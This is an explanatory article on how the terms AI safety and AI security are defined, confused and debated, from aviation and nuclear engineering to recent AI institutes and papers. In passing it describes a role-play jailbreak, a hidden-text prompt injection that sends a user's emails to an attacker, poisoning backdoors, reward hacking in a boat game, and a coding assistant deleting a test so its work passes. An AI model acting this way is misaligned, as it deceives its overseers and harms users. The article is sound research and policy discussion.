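# AI safety and AI security: how the two terms are used, confused and contested

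## Safety and security before AI, and how AI took over both words

AI safety and AI security are the usual names for work on preventing harm that involves artificial intelligence. In its narrow sense, AI safety means preventing unintended harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian it failed to detect. In its wider sense, it means preventing any serious harm from AI, including harm that people use AI to cause on purpose. AI security in the narrow sense means protecting AI systems from attackers, such as a thief who wants to copy a company's model. Governments often use the term more broadly, to mean protecting a country and its citizens from threats that AI makes possible. People often switch between these senses. Since 2025, the British and American governments have both removed the word "safety" from the names of AI institutes they had founded.

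Both words are much older than AI. Engineers had used them, and disagreed about them, for decades before anyone applied them to language models.

### The engineering distinction

In aviation, safety work such as maintenance deals with parts that wear out, while security work such as passenger screening deals with people who might want to bring a bomb on board. A mechanic inspects an engine at fixed intervals and replaces a fan blade before it cracks. Nobody wants the blade to crack, and the metal does not behave differently because of the inspection schedule. But someone planning an attack can study the screening and try whatever it misses.

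The same distinction applies in nuclear power. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes nuclear safety as the prevention of accidents and unintended harm, and nuclear security as the prevention of harm by malicious actors. Safety engineers deal with a pump that fails and lets a reactor overheat, while guards and the people who vet staff deal with a thief who wants the plant's uranium or an employee who opens a valve to sabotage the plant. Diplomats have also handled the two subjects in separate negotiations and treaties.

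The two kinds of work also developed different methods. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993), a survey of computer systems whose failure can have serious consequences, describes how safety engineers work. They start from the accident, which Rushby defines as an unplanned event that results in death, injury, illness, damage to property or harm to the environment, and reason back to the hazards, the conditions that could lead to it. In air traffic control, the accident is a mid-air collision. The control system cannot make pilots alert or skilful, so its designers define the hazard as two planes coming closer than, say, two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and work out how that could happen. They design the hazard away if they can, and otherwise add warning devices or special procedures.

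One of Rushby's examples, taken from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when certain readings exceed their limits. The safer version starts with every reading flagged as dangerous and clears the normal ones one by one. If it stalls halfway, the plant shuts down unnecessarily, which makes it unreliable but not dangerous. If the program instead started with every reading marked as normal and then flagged the bad ones, a stall could leave dangerous readings marked as normal, and the reactor might keep running. The safer version protects against stalls but not against an intruder who clears all the flags, a threat the example doesn't include.

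That omission was typical of safety engineering, which traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, as Paul (2015) writes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*. He says this changed because of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and standards bodies began to revisit their industrial safety standards.

Security engineers had an opponent in mind from the start, and in computing that opponent was at first a spy. Rushby describes secure systems as those that people can trust to keep secrets. He says the main concern had traditionally been unauthorised disclosure, with the integrity of information and denial of service to legitimate users secondary. An influential 1970s model by Bell and La Padula reflects this priority. A program may read only data classified at or below its own level and write only data at or above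 it, so a secret can move up the hierarchy but not down.

These three concerns became the standard aims of information security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that people without permission cannot read the information, integrity means that they cannot alter it, and availability means that people with permission can access it when they need it. A hospital loses confidentiality when its patient records leak, integrity when an intruder changes the blood types in them, and availability when criminals lock them and demand a ransom. Somebody may well die in the second and third cases, but the aims cover only information and services.

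### Engineers disagreed about the definitions

The division between safety and security was never quite tidy. Rushby noted in the early 1990s that the relationship between the two was "much debated". Some computer scientists treated both as attributes of a single quality, dependability. They considered a system safe if it had no catastrophic failures and secure if it could be depended on to prevent unauthorised access. Rushby also pointed out that the safety engineer's method could be applied to security, by treating the unauthorised disclosure of information as the accident and reasoning back from there.

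In *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), Burns, McDermid and Dobson distinguish the two terms by the kind of harm a service could cause. Gleirscher and Kugele reproduce the definitions in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety engineering. A service is safety-critical if its behaviour could be enough to cause "absolute harm" to resources its operator is responsible for. It is security-critical if its behaviour could cause "relative harm" to those resources, but never absolute harm. The natural reading is that a death is an absolute harm because it is a loss whatever anyone does afterwards, whereas a leaked contract bid harms a firm only relative to a rival who uses it. Neither definition mentions an attacker, which is surprising today.

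Taken literally, these definitions do not overlap, so a service that could cause absolute harm cannot be security-critical. A reactor's shutdown system would fall under safety even if sabotage were the only fear.

Gleirscher and Kugele tried to reconcile this with the view of security as confidentiality, integrity and availability. In their account, safety and security both protect an asset from an undesired event that some agent causes. In security, the asset is information, the event is unauthorised access and the agent is an attacker. In safety, the asset is people, animals or the environment, the event is harm to them and the agent is the system itself.

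Another way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of harm. A blog post, *Safety Versus Security*, repeats the slogan that safety keeps the system from harming the world and security keeps the world from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese engineering terms, uses the same test.

Direction, intention and kind of harm usually give the same answer, which may be why the disagreement could go on for so long without stopping anyone's work. They come apart in quite ordinary cases, though. Here are four things that could go wrong at a nuclear plant, sorted by each test:

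| Event | By intention | By direction of harm | By kind of harm (Burns, McDermid and Dobson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corroded pipe bursts and releases radiation | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Lightning destroys control equipment | Safety | Security | Safety, if the equipment's failure could kill |
| A saboteur causes a release of radiation | Security | Security first, then safety | Safety |
| A thief copies the staff's pay records | Security | Security | Security |

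The example in the lightning row also comes up in practice. Engineers who run electricity grids use "security" to mean a network's ability to withstand sudden disturbances, and a lightning strike is a standard example.

In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of "safety" and "security" and identified the main distinctions behind them, system against environment and malicious against accidental, which give the framework its name. Someone who says "security" may have either contrast in mind, or both. They then mapped the definitions used in three industries (the power grid, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks) onto the framework and found inconsistencies and overlaps. They did this because several engineering disciplines have to work together on critical infrastructure, and a misunderstanding about words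 at the design stage wastes time and can leave some risks uncovered. Piètre-Cambacédès has also written that there are dozens of explicit definitions, ranging from "slightly different to completely incompatible" (quoted in *Safety Versus Security*).

Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* that people make definitions and can include or exclude what they like, so they should ask which definitions best help them achieve the property they want. That seems right, and it means that AI researchers cannot use engineering history to determine the correct meaning of either word.

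### How AI took over both words

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the phrase "AI safety" to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. AI safety did not begin as a branch of safety engineering. Its original aim was to ensure that a superintelligent system would share human values and stay under human control. "Safety" meant protecting humanity from the AI itself rather than from human attackers.

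This doesn't fit neatly into the older distinction. When an AI resists its makers and harms people, no human intended the harm, so by the test of human intention it counts as an accident, like a burst pipe. But a superintelligence might look for ways to evade the people inspecting it, as an attacker would.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, brought the phrase closer to ordinary engineering and concentrated on accidents in machine-learning systems. One problem it covered was avoiding negative side effects, as when a warehouse robot told only to work fast knocks boxes off the shelves. Another was safe exploration, or keeping a system that learns by trial and error from trying something disastrous. A third was scalable oversight, or supervising a system that does more than people have time to check. The paper acknowledged security, in the sense of protection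 against malicious actors, as a distinct but closely related field.

Not everyone kept to that boundary. Qi and colleagues recount that by 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues were placing many security problems under AI safety. In 2023 Thacker, a writer from the security side, proposed the opposite, with AI safety as part of AI security.

Meanwhile, a second body of research had developed that used the vocabulary of attack and defence. Two papers from 2014, one by Szegedy and colleagues and one by Goodfellow and colleagues, studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a model get them wrong. Other researchers studied data poisoning, where an attacker adds bad examples to a model's training data, and others worked out how to extract private training data from a finished model. The aims of information security apply fairly easily to these attacks. Qi and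 colleagues classify poisoning as damaging the integrity of the training data, adversarial examples as damaging the integrity of the model's answers, and extraction as breaching confidentiality. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded work on defences through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception.

The two groups knew about each other. A 2021 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had both "security" and "safety" in its title, and its organisers noted the groups' differing perspectives and called for collaboration. Both groups then began working on large language models. Developers trained the models on human feedback to behave acceptably, and filtered their inputs and outputs. Qi and colleagues credit the safety community with this effort and the security community with showing that attackers could get around both the training and the filters.

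### Five terms

Most arguments about where safety ends and security begins come down to a few kinds of event.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, a medical chatbot might recommend the wrong dose because of an error in its training data, and a patient who follows the advice falls ill.

AI researchers use "misuse" to mean deliberately using an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing letters from a bank. Safety engineers also use the word for mistakes made without any intent to harm. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists "foreseeable misuse" with operational errors as an ordinary source of safety risk, and there it can cover a driver who trusts a lane-keeping aid on a road without markings. When an engineer and an AI researcher agree that safety includes misuse, the engineer may therefore mean the driver and the researcher the fraudster.

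Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A small example is a coding assistant that, when asked to fix a program so that it passes a test, deletes the test instead.

The remaining two terms describe attacks on models by an adversary, an agent that deliberately looks for weaknesses and exploits them. Developers equip models with guardrails, measures meant to stop harmful outputs or actions. A jailbreak is an input that bypasses these guardrails. For example, a user who is refused a recipe for poison may get it by telling the model to play a chemist in a novel. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads while doing its job. Somebody might hide an instruction in white text on a web page, so that an assistant summarising the page sends its user's private emails to the person who wrote the instruction. The user is the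 adversary in the first example and the victim in the second. Usage is looser in practice. Lin and colleagues, for instance, describe an attacker who uses prompt injection to force a model past its own safety filters and produce malicious code, which is closer to a jailbreak.

### Two institutes with "safety" in their names

In November 2023 Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the United States announced an institute of the same name inside its technical standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

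NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published earlier in 2023, had already defined safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It recommends that AI safety draw on fields such as transport and healthcare, and it refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity framework for security. The scope of the new institute for AI safety was still disputed. Qi and colleagues mention a heated debate about it on a panel of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the American government. Some people there were uneasy about expanded definitions of AI safety, while others replied that nobody could meet the objectives of safety without expanding the definition.

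AISI defined both AI safety and AI security in its founding overview, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Qi and colleagues consider those definitions compatible with their own distinction, which is based on the direction of harm: safety means preventing harm that a system might inflict on the outside world, and security means protecting the system from malicious actors. Safety in this sense can include harm that people intend. If a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack, the harm still runs outwards from the system, so an institute for AI safety can work on the case without going beyond what its name covers.

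## The case for two separate fields

Some researchers want AI safety and AI security to remain separate fields with separate definitions, though they accept that the two overlap. Their main argument is that accidents and attackers behave so differently that a measure which works well against accidents can fail completely against an attacker. People who use one word for both fields may not notice this until an attack happens.

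### A check that stops noise but not a forger

Lin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a message, m, that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. To let Bob tell whether it arrived intact, she attaches a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message by a fixed, public method. She uses a common kind called a CRC, so the checksum is S = CRC(m). Bob applies the same method to the message he receives, m′, and checks whether CRC(m′) = S.

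A 32-bit checksum has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If noise scrambles the message thoroughly, the garbled version will match the checksum by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases. On a line that scrambled a million messages a day, Bob would miss one garbled message roughly every twelve years.

Now suppose Eve wants to change "pay £100" to "pay £900". She writes the new message, calculates its checksum with the same public method and sends both. Bob's check will pass every time she does this. A 64-bit checksum would make accidental matches billions of times rarer, but it would be no better at detecting Eve's change.

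To stop her, Alice and Bob need a secret. With a message authentication code, Alice sends S = MAC(m, k), where k is a key that only she and Bob know. Eve can still write a false message, but without k she can only guess its code. If the code is 32 bits long, a single guess has the same chance of success as random noise, one in 4.3 billion. But Eve can keep guessing, and if Bob's computer accepted a million attempts a second, she could try every value in about 72 minutes, so designers usually make the codes longer.

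The example is good, but it only works in one direction. A message authentication code catches noise as well as forgery, so a security tool can do this safety job. It is less convenient for Alice, who has to share a secret key with Bob. Safety engineers also have error-correcting codes, which, unlike authentication codes, let Bob repair a damaged message.

### Dividing by intent

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as the property of a system that avoids causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as the property of a system that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and preserves its confidentiality, integrity and availability when adversaries are present.

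On their account, a security problem has three elements, which are an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is whatever has value, such as a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The adversary is someone who intends harm, such as a thief. The vulnerability is a weakness the adversary can exploit, such as a server that nobody has updated. If any of the three is missing, there is no security problem. Security would therefore be unnecessary in a world without malicious intent, according to slides from October 2025 that present the work of Lin and colleagues. Safety would still be needed, because a self-driving car could fail to detect a pedestrian in heavy rain. Misalignment also counts as a safety problem on this account, since no human intends the harm.

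The slides also show why the cause of a problem matters to whoever has to fix it. A chatbot might give a patient the same dangerous medical advice because it learned from biased training data or because someone used prompt injection. The developer needs to improve the training in the first case and to check and filter the model's inputs in the second.

Two car incidents also show that a remedy for a safety failure may not prevent an attack. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. The system failed to detect her correctly, its emergency braking was off and the human safety driver was distracted. In 2015 hackers took control of a Jeep's steering and brakes over the internet, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. The slides list fail-safe mechanisms and better combination of sensor data as remedies for the Uber case, and network isolation and secure updates for the Jeep.

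### Dividing by what needs protection

Qi and colleagues distinguish the fields by their objectives, with safety protecting the world from the system and security protecting the system from attackers. They also compare the fields' threat models (who or what researchers expect to cause trouble), the way researchers frame the problem, and governance.

The objective affects what researchers count as a failure. If an attacker extracts private medical records from a model, confidentiality has failed, whether or not the attacker ever uses the records. Security researchers can therefore study a property such as confidentiality without first predicting the damage its loss would cause. Safety researchers usually have to deal more directly with the damage, and Qi and colleagues note that this often requires knowledge of society as well as of machines.

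The threat model affects how researchers should judge a measure. Training language models to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though determined attackers can get past it. Critics sometimes conclude from such attacks that the training is worthless, but Qi and colleagues think they should ask separately how well it works with and without an attacker. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier result from image recognition, in which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that a defence attackers had already bypassed could still make a system considerably more robust to common kinds of image corruption.

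In governance, the two fields need different experts and rules, as maintenance and passenger screening do in aviation. Legal liability may differ too. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that an American court could hold a company liable for harm its model caused if the company had installed no guardrails. If the company had followed best practice and users deliberately bypassed the guardrails, the court might instead find that the users broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The law is unsettled, partly because no accepted standard exists for defending language models against such attacks.

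Qi and colleagues also worry that one field can crowd out the other. They searched a 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on a family of language models and found 299 matches for "safety" but only five for "security", none of which concerned the security of the AI itself. The word count is suggestive but weak evidence, because developers who use "safety" in the broad sense can discuss attacks at length without writing "security".

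### Average loss and worst-case loss

The deepest difference in this framework is in how researchers frame the problem. Once safety researchers have identified an accidental fault, its frequency tends to stay fairly stable, so they can estimate it from enough data. Attackers, however, adapt when defences change, so past frequencies are a poor guide. Qi and colleagues connect this difference to two kinds of mathematical problem.

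In safety, the developer typically minimises the expected loss:

min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

θ stands for the model settings that the developer can change, x for an input, and D for the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. L is the loss, a number that measures how bad the result is. E means the average over D, so common inputs count for more than rare ones.

In security, the developer minimises the largest loss that an adversary can cause:

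min over θ of max over a in A of L(θ, a)

A is the set of actions the adversary can take, and a is one of them. The formula contains no frequencies because the adversary will choose the most damaging action. Mathematicians call this a minimax problem.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens by accident once in a million times but that an attacker who controls what leads to it can cause every time. Suppose a chatbot has such a fault, and let the loss L be 1 when the fault occurs and 0 otherwise. With ten million ordinary requests a day, the chatbot fails about ten times, and its expected loss is 0.000001 per request. An attacker who has found a request that triggers the fault can send it ten thousand times and get ten thousand failures, so the worst-case loss is 1 per request.

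Now suppose the developer fixes the requests that cause most of the accidental failures, so that these failures fall from ten a day to one. The expected loss falls by 90 per cent, but the worst-case loss is still 1, because the attacker needs only one request that still works. A safety team could reasonably celebrate this fix, but a security team would still consider the system vulnerable.

This is why researchers in the two fields give such different weight to a single failure. In security research, according to Qi and colleagues, one successful adaptive attack (one designed to get around a particular defence) is often enough to discredit the defence. A safety researcher who learns of one failure will first want to know how rare it is.

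The two problems also lead to different ways of training a model. To make a chatbot refuse prohibited requests, developers collect many examples through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and then adjust the model so that it is less likely to comply with such requests. This minimises the model's average error on the collected examples, so an attacker can look for a request unlike any of them. In adversarial training, the developer instead searches for the small changes to an input that most increase the model's error and trains the model on the altered inputs. The usual version of this method combines the two approaches by taking the worst case over changes to each input and then averaging over the inputs.

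The contrast fits machine learning better than it fits safety engineering in general. The designers of the reactor shutdown program in Rushby's survey made a stall harmless rather than calculating how often it would happen and accepting the average. Qi and colleagues themselves say that where failure would be catastrophic, the harm has to stay bounded even in the worst case. Security engineers, meanwhile, rely on probabilities when they choose the length of an authentication code. So worst-case reasoning seems to belong wherever a single failure would be intolerable, whether or not there is an attacker.

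### How each field can damage the other

A measure that helps safety can harm security, and vice versa, so separate teams cannot simply work independently of each other.

Openness is the simplest example. Making a model easier to inspect helps engineers find its faults, but Lin and colleagues point out that it may also help attackers find weaknesses. If a bank published the signs its fraud detector uses to flag payments, customers might discover that it wrongly blocks people on holiday, and fraudsters would learn what to avoid. Openness can also help defenders, because an explanation of a model's decision may reveal that somebody has manipulated the model. Whether openness does more good than harm depends a good deal on who gets the information.

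Safety equipment can also give attackers a way in. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air software update channels as examples. An update channel lets a manufacturer quickly correct a dangerous fault in a million cars, but an intruder who gains control of it can reach the same cars. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that emergency shutdown mechanisms need protection from tampering.

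Security measures can also make a system less safe. Adversarial training makes a model more robust against attacks, but Qi and colleagues cite research by Tsipras and colleagues (2018) showing that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A hospital that used it to protect a diagnostic model from doctored scans might find that the model made more mistakes on genuine ones. Qi and colleagues also cite Moayeri and colleagues (2022), who found a trade-off between robustness against attackers and robustness against natural changes in the data.

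The two fields can reach opposite verdicts on the same measure, such as watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text or images as the work of an AI. When nobody tries to remove a watermark, it helps honest publishers and readers recognise machine-made material. But a determined attacker may well remove it. For text, Qi and colleagues argue that removal is always possible in principle, because an unmarked document with the same meaning always exists. Lawmakers who require watermarks can therefore expect fewer innocent mix-ups, but they shouldn't expect the requirement to stop a disinformation campaign.

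Both papers call for separate definitions but recommend that organisations manage the two kinds of risk together. Protecting a system against attack can mean giving up some everyday accuracy, and neither the safety team nor the security team can decide well alone how much to give up. Safety also often depends on security, because an attacker can disable the guardrails that prevent harm. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend red-teaming for both kinds of failure, and monitoring for both dangerous malfunctions and signs of a break-in. Qi and colleagues ask red-teamers to state which threat model they are using, because early tests of language models rarely included the attacks that security researchers would have tried.

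Separate definitions might still make this cooperation harder. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposes a similar division between protecting people from AI and protecting AI from malicious people, but the lawyer concedes that rigid categories could reinforce the barriers between teams. One possible answer is an assurance framework by Johnson and Kelly (2018), which *Not All Anquan Is the Same* describes with approval. Under this framework, safety and security staff carry out their own checks fairly independently but exchange the information the other side needs. This treats the barrier as a problem of organisation, which seems right, though a shared vocabulary would presumably help too.

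### The two versions are not equivalent

The two versions differ on how to classify a fraudster who gets fake bank letters from a chatbot simply by asking. Qi and colleagues would class this as a safety problem, because the AI system is causing harm to the outside world. Under Lin and colleagues' definition it cannot be a safety problem, because the fraudster intends the harm. Their definition of security doesn't clearly cover it either, since the fraudster has not attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. Elsewhere in the paper they do assign deliberate misuse to security, which suggests that the formal definition is narrower than they intended.

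The framework of Qi and colleagues has a related difficulty, because its dimensions can place the same case in different fields. The fraud belongs to safety by its objective, but it involves an adversary, which is typical of security. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries have become increasingly important in safety work. The difficulty is less damaging for them than it would be for Lin and colleagues, because Qi and colleagues offer their framework as a middle ground for people who disagree about definitions. It describes what the two fields have tended to emphasise, so it can't be expected to sort every case.

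Both versions also need some way to recognise an adversary. Qi and colleagues admit a grey area between adversarial and ordinary use, because people who feed an AI strange or provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun can still make it behave badly. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned offensive within 16 hours in 2016. Some of its users may have wanted to do damage, and others were probably just playing. A developer reading the logs may be unable to tell the two groups apart, because both could type the same things.

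The October 2025 slides deal with this by placing cases on a spectrum from pure accident to pure attack. Natural failures such as broken hardware are at one end, targeted attacks are at the other, and negligence is in the middle. That placement is sensible, because a company that keeps putting off an important software update doesn't intend any harm, but its carelessness may let a thief in. A spectrum is more realistic than two separate categories, but it is also a retreat from the paper's aim of drawing precise boundaries between the fields.

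### Rival definitions and replies since 2025

Other writers still draw the line in different places. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) keeps two terms but defines safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, and in line with human values. This definition depends on neither intent nor the direction of harm, so a company that deliberately built a discriminatory hiring system would violate safety in Cisco's sense. For security, Cisco adds accountability to the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines security as protection against adversarial compromise, much as Lin and colleagues do, but treats security as part of safety.

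Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, distinguishes three kinds of problem. AI systems can misbehave when nobody is attacking them, attackers can construct inputs that make a system do what they want, and attackers can use AI as a tool, for instance to generate dangerous content. The fraudster who gets help from a chatbot belongs in the third category. The three-way distinction also suggests that the two-way divisions run into difficulty because they have one category too few.

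The meaning of "security" once seemed more settled than that of "safety". Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that experts agreed that security meant protecting models from threats such as hacking, data breaches and poisoning, and disagreed only about safety. It also warned that overly rigid definitions could backfire. By July 2026 this agreement seemed weaker. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that "AI security" may mean either protecting AI systems from cyber threats or the implications of advanced AI for national security. It recommends a standard taxonomy, which it ranks ninth for cost-effectiveness.

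*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) challenges the separation more directly. It gives the example of a company whose AI agent, a model that can take actions through software tools, handles refunds under the rule that any refund above $50 needs approval. The rule is a security requirement if the company has in mind a dishonest customer tricking the agent into breaking it, and a safety requirement if the company has in mind the agent breaking it by mistake. The rule itself doesn't show which is meant. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, for the safety and security of agents, and decided not to sort the requirements into two groups, writing that doing so "obscures more than it clarifies".

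Their results also bear on the claim that the two fields need different tools. In three of the benchmarks, they found that ordinary software could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements without relying on the model's judgement, and 95 per cent of those needed only simple checks. In the refund example, the company could write a program that blocks any payment above $50 unless an approval is on file. The check would work whether the request came from a fraudster or from a model's mistake. Replacing the model with a better one is less reliable. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that violated a requirement from 52 to 20 per cent.

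Hong and colleagues show that a single rule can guard against both accidents and attacks, but a company can't necessarily test the rule in the same way for both. To show that the refund program prevents mistakes, the company has to confirm that the check runs before every payment. Showing that the program also stops fraud requires making sure that nobody can forge an approval.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* makes this kind of argument in reply to the objection that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. It points out that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine, yet doctors still need to distinguish them. In its example, a manufacturer claims that its self-driving car has a safeguard for every hazardous situation the engineers identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's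 perception system, so the claim about hazards fails. Reviewers who treat everything as one kind of problem might ask only whether the engineers had listed enough hazards, and never ask for a threat model, evidence that the signature check works or controls on the companies that supply the software.

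## The case for one word that covers both

Other people would rather have one word for the whole subject. They see accidents and attacks as different causes of the same problem, an AI system hurting someone. Suppose an AI system running a town's water treatment adds far too much chlorine, either because a sensor has worn out or because an intruder has altered its readings. The water makes people ill either way, and the town needs the same alarm, manual shut-off and bottled water. The operators may not know the cause for the first few hours, so they wouldn't know whom to call if one team handled accidents and another handled attacks.

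People who want a single word disagree about which one it should be. Some put security inside safety, and others put safety inside security.

### Safety as the wider word

The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, uses "safety" broadly. The first edition (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Its examples of what to avoid are giving users dangerous information, "being used for nefarious purposes" and causing great damage by malfunctioning when the stakes are high. It defines security as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code.

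The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), keeps the definition of security word for word but changes the definition of safety. A safe system is now one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Robustness, which in 2025 meant behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, now also includes withstanding malicious users who try to make the system act harmfully. The broad sense of safety is therefore more explicit than in 2025.

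Neither definition quite puts security inside safety, though. A thief who copies a model's source code and never uses it has breached security, but the model hasn't harmed anyone. The 2026 glossary gives poor cybersecurity as an example of a risk factor, because it could help malicious people obtain and misuse a system. This makes security a means to safety, which is a weaker claim than calling it part of safety.

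*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) also uses "safety" broadly. Its priorities include developing secure systems and secure infrastructure for testing models. Lin and colleagues, who prefer separate definitions, suggest that fear of catastrophe helped broaden "safety", since influential reports came to treat it as the effort to manage every risk from advanced AI.

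### Why attackers might belong under safety

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give technical reasons for including attackers. They divide safety research on machine learning (ML) into four problems:

- robustness, or withstanding hazards
- monitoring, or identifying them
- alignment, or steering the system towards the right aims
- systemic safety, or reducing hazards in the system's surroundings

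Robustness covers both adversaries and "black swans", extreme events that past experience gives little warning of. Cybersecurity comes under systemic safety because an attacker could take control of an AI system through a flaw in the ordinary software around it.

They describe risk as how common a hazard is, multiplied by how exposed people are to it and by how much damage it does. In their example of a wet floor, a fan dries the floor, a warning sign keeps people off it, and a young adult who slips is less likely than an old one to be seriously injured. The formula is the same whether somebody spilled the water by accident or poured it out on purpose. But intent can still change the numbers, because a person who wants others to slip will pour the water where most of them walk and take away the sign.

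Their argument about proxies is stronger. A proxy is a measure that stands in for what a developer wants, such as points in a boat-racing game. In one such game, an AI system earned a high score without finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The same problem can arise if a developer trains one neural network to judge the work of another, and trains the second to get the highest marks it can. The second network may find and exploit mistakes in the judge's marking, much as an attacker finds an adversarial example. The judge therefore needs the kind of robustness that security researchers study, even though nobody intends any harm.

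This is a problem for anyone who divides the fields by human intent, because here an accident behaves like an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for it by including among adversarial hazards a "person, system, or force" that aims to attack, subvert or deceive. They mark six of their twelve research topics, including work on proxies, as helping against such hazards.

Some tools also serve both safety and security. An attacker might plant a backdoor in a face-recognition system by poisoning its training data, so that it opens a door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. A model can also acquire abilities that nobody planted, as larger GPT-3 models did with arithmetic. In both cases the developer has to look for something without knowing it is there. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore class both as hidden functionality, and suggest that researchers test their detection methods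 by planting functions of their own. A detector for unusual behaviour could likewise warn operators of a fault or a new kind of misuse.

They say, more cautiously, that training against attackers may also prepare a system for rare accidents. Moayeri and colleagues found a trade-off between robustness to attackers and robustness to natural changes, which is a reason to remain cautious.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the whole programme to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. A system may have the right aims without being able to withstand attackers, and vice versa, so developers need several layers of protection. That is a good argument for planning the layers together, though people could do that without giving them all the same name.

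### Security as the wider word

In *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023), Thacker proposed the opposite order, with "AI security" as the overarching term. He places alignment and safety under it. He sums up alignment as preventing AI from killing us, and by safety he means preventing a model from saying harmful things, such as how to make a bomb. In his scheme, red-teaming tests models for safety in that sense.

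He also proposes names for three more traditional kinds of security work. Application security deals with flaws in products built on AI, which often appear when developers connect a model to other functions. Model security deals with theft, data poisoning and attacks through suppliers. Project security deals with flaws in frameworks such as the open-source tools that developers use to build AI products.

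Thacker's reasons are practical. Students can't easily find a subject if its name is ambiguous, job applicants can't tell what a post involves, and people argue because they define the same words differently. These are good reasons to agree on a set of terms, but they don't explain why security should be at the top. He says he will try to update the scheme if usage changes.

A better argument for his order is that protection against an attacker can also protect against accidents, as Alice's authentication code does against noise. But a secure system is not necessarily safe. A medical chatbot could resist every jailbreak and still give an honest patient the wrong dose. Thacker's scheme similarly has no obvious place for a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian, because the car has said nothing harmful and nobody has attacked it.

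The vocabulary is still unsettled, but Axios reported in February 2025 that AI researchers and ethical hackers, who look for weaknesses with permission, were already including safety concerns in security tests. Chris Sestito, chief executive of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that people shouldn't casually assign one problem to "the bias side" and another to "the content side". He warned that this could get "very out of control very quickly". He also feared that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they do in arguments about social media, when it also includes work such as keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

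His nuclear example shows how a strict boundary can leave a gap. A model that reveals a weapons secret has both leaked confidential information, which is a security team's concern, and given a user dangerous help, which is a safety team's concern. If each team assumes the other is handling the problem, nobody may test for it. The fraudster who simply asks a chatbot for fake bank letters falls into a similar gap between Lin and colleagues' definitions. A broad definition of safety covers both cases, so nobody has to decide which team each one belongs to.

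### The risk of assumed coverage

Readers may think a broad word covers more than it does. Axios found that some people use "safety" for reliable operation, such as a car stopping at a red light, while others include deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks. A company that promises "safe AI" in the first sense can easily leave a customer believing it has dealt with those problems too.

An organisation's name can create the same impression. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Initiative. Huang, who helped to lead two of its four working groups, wrote in *AI Safety vs. AI Security: Navigating the Commonality and Differences* (2024) that the initiative would begin with AI security and aimed to cover both subjects in the long term. He wrote that security had well-established terms while safety lacked common definitions, which may be why security came first. Someone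 who saw only the initiative's name would probably have expected it to work on safety from the start.

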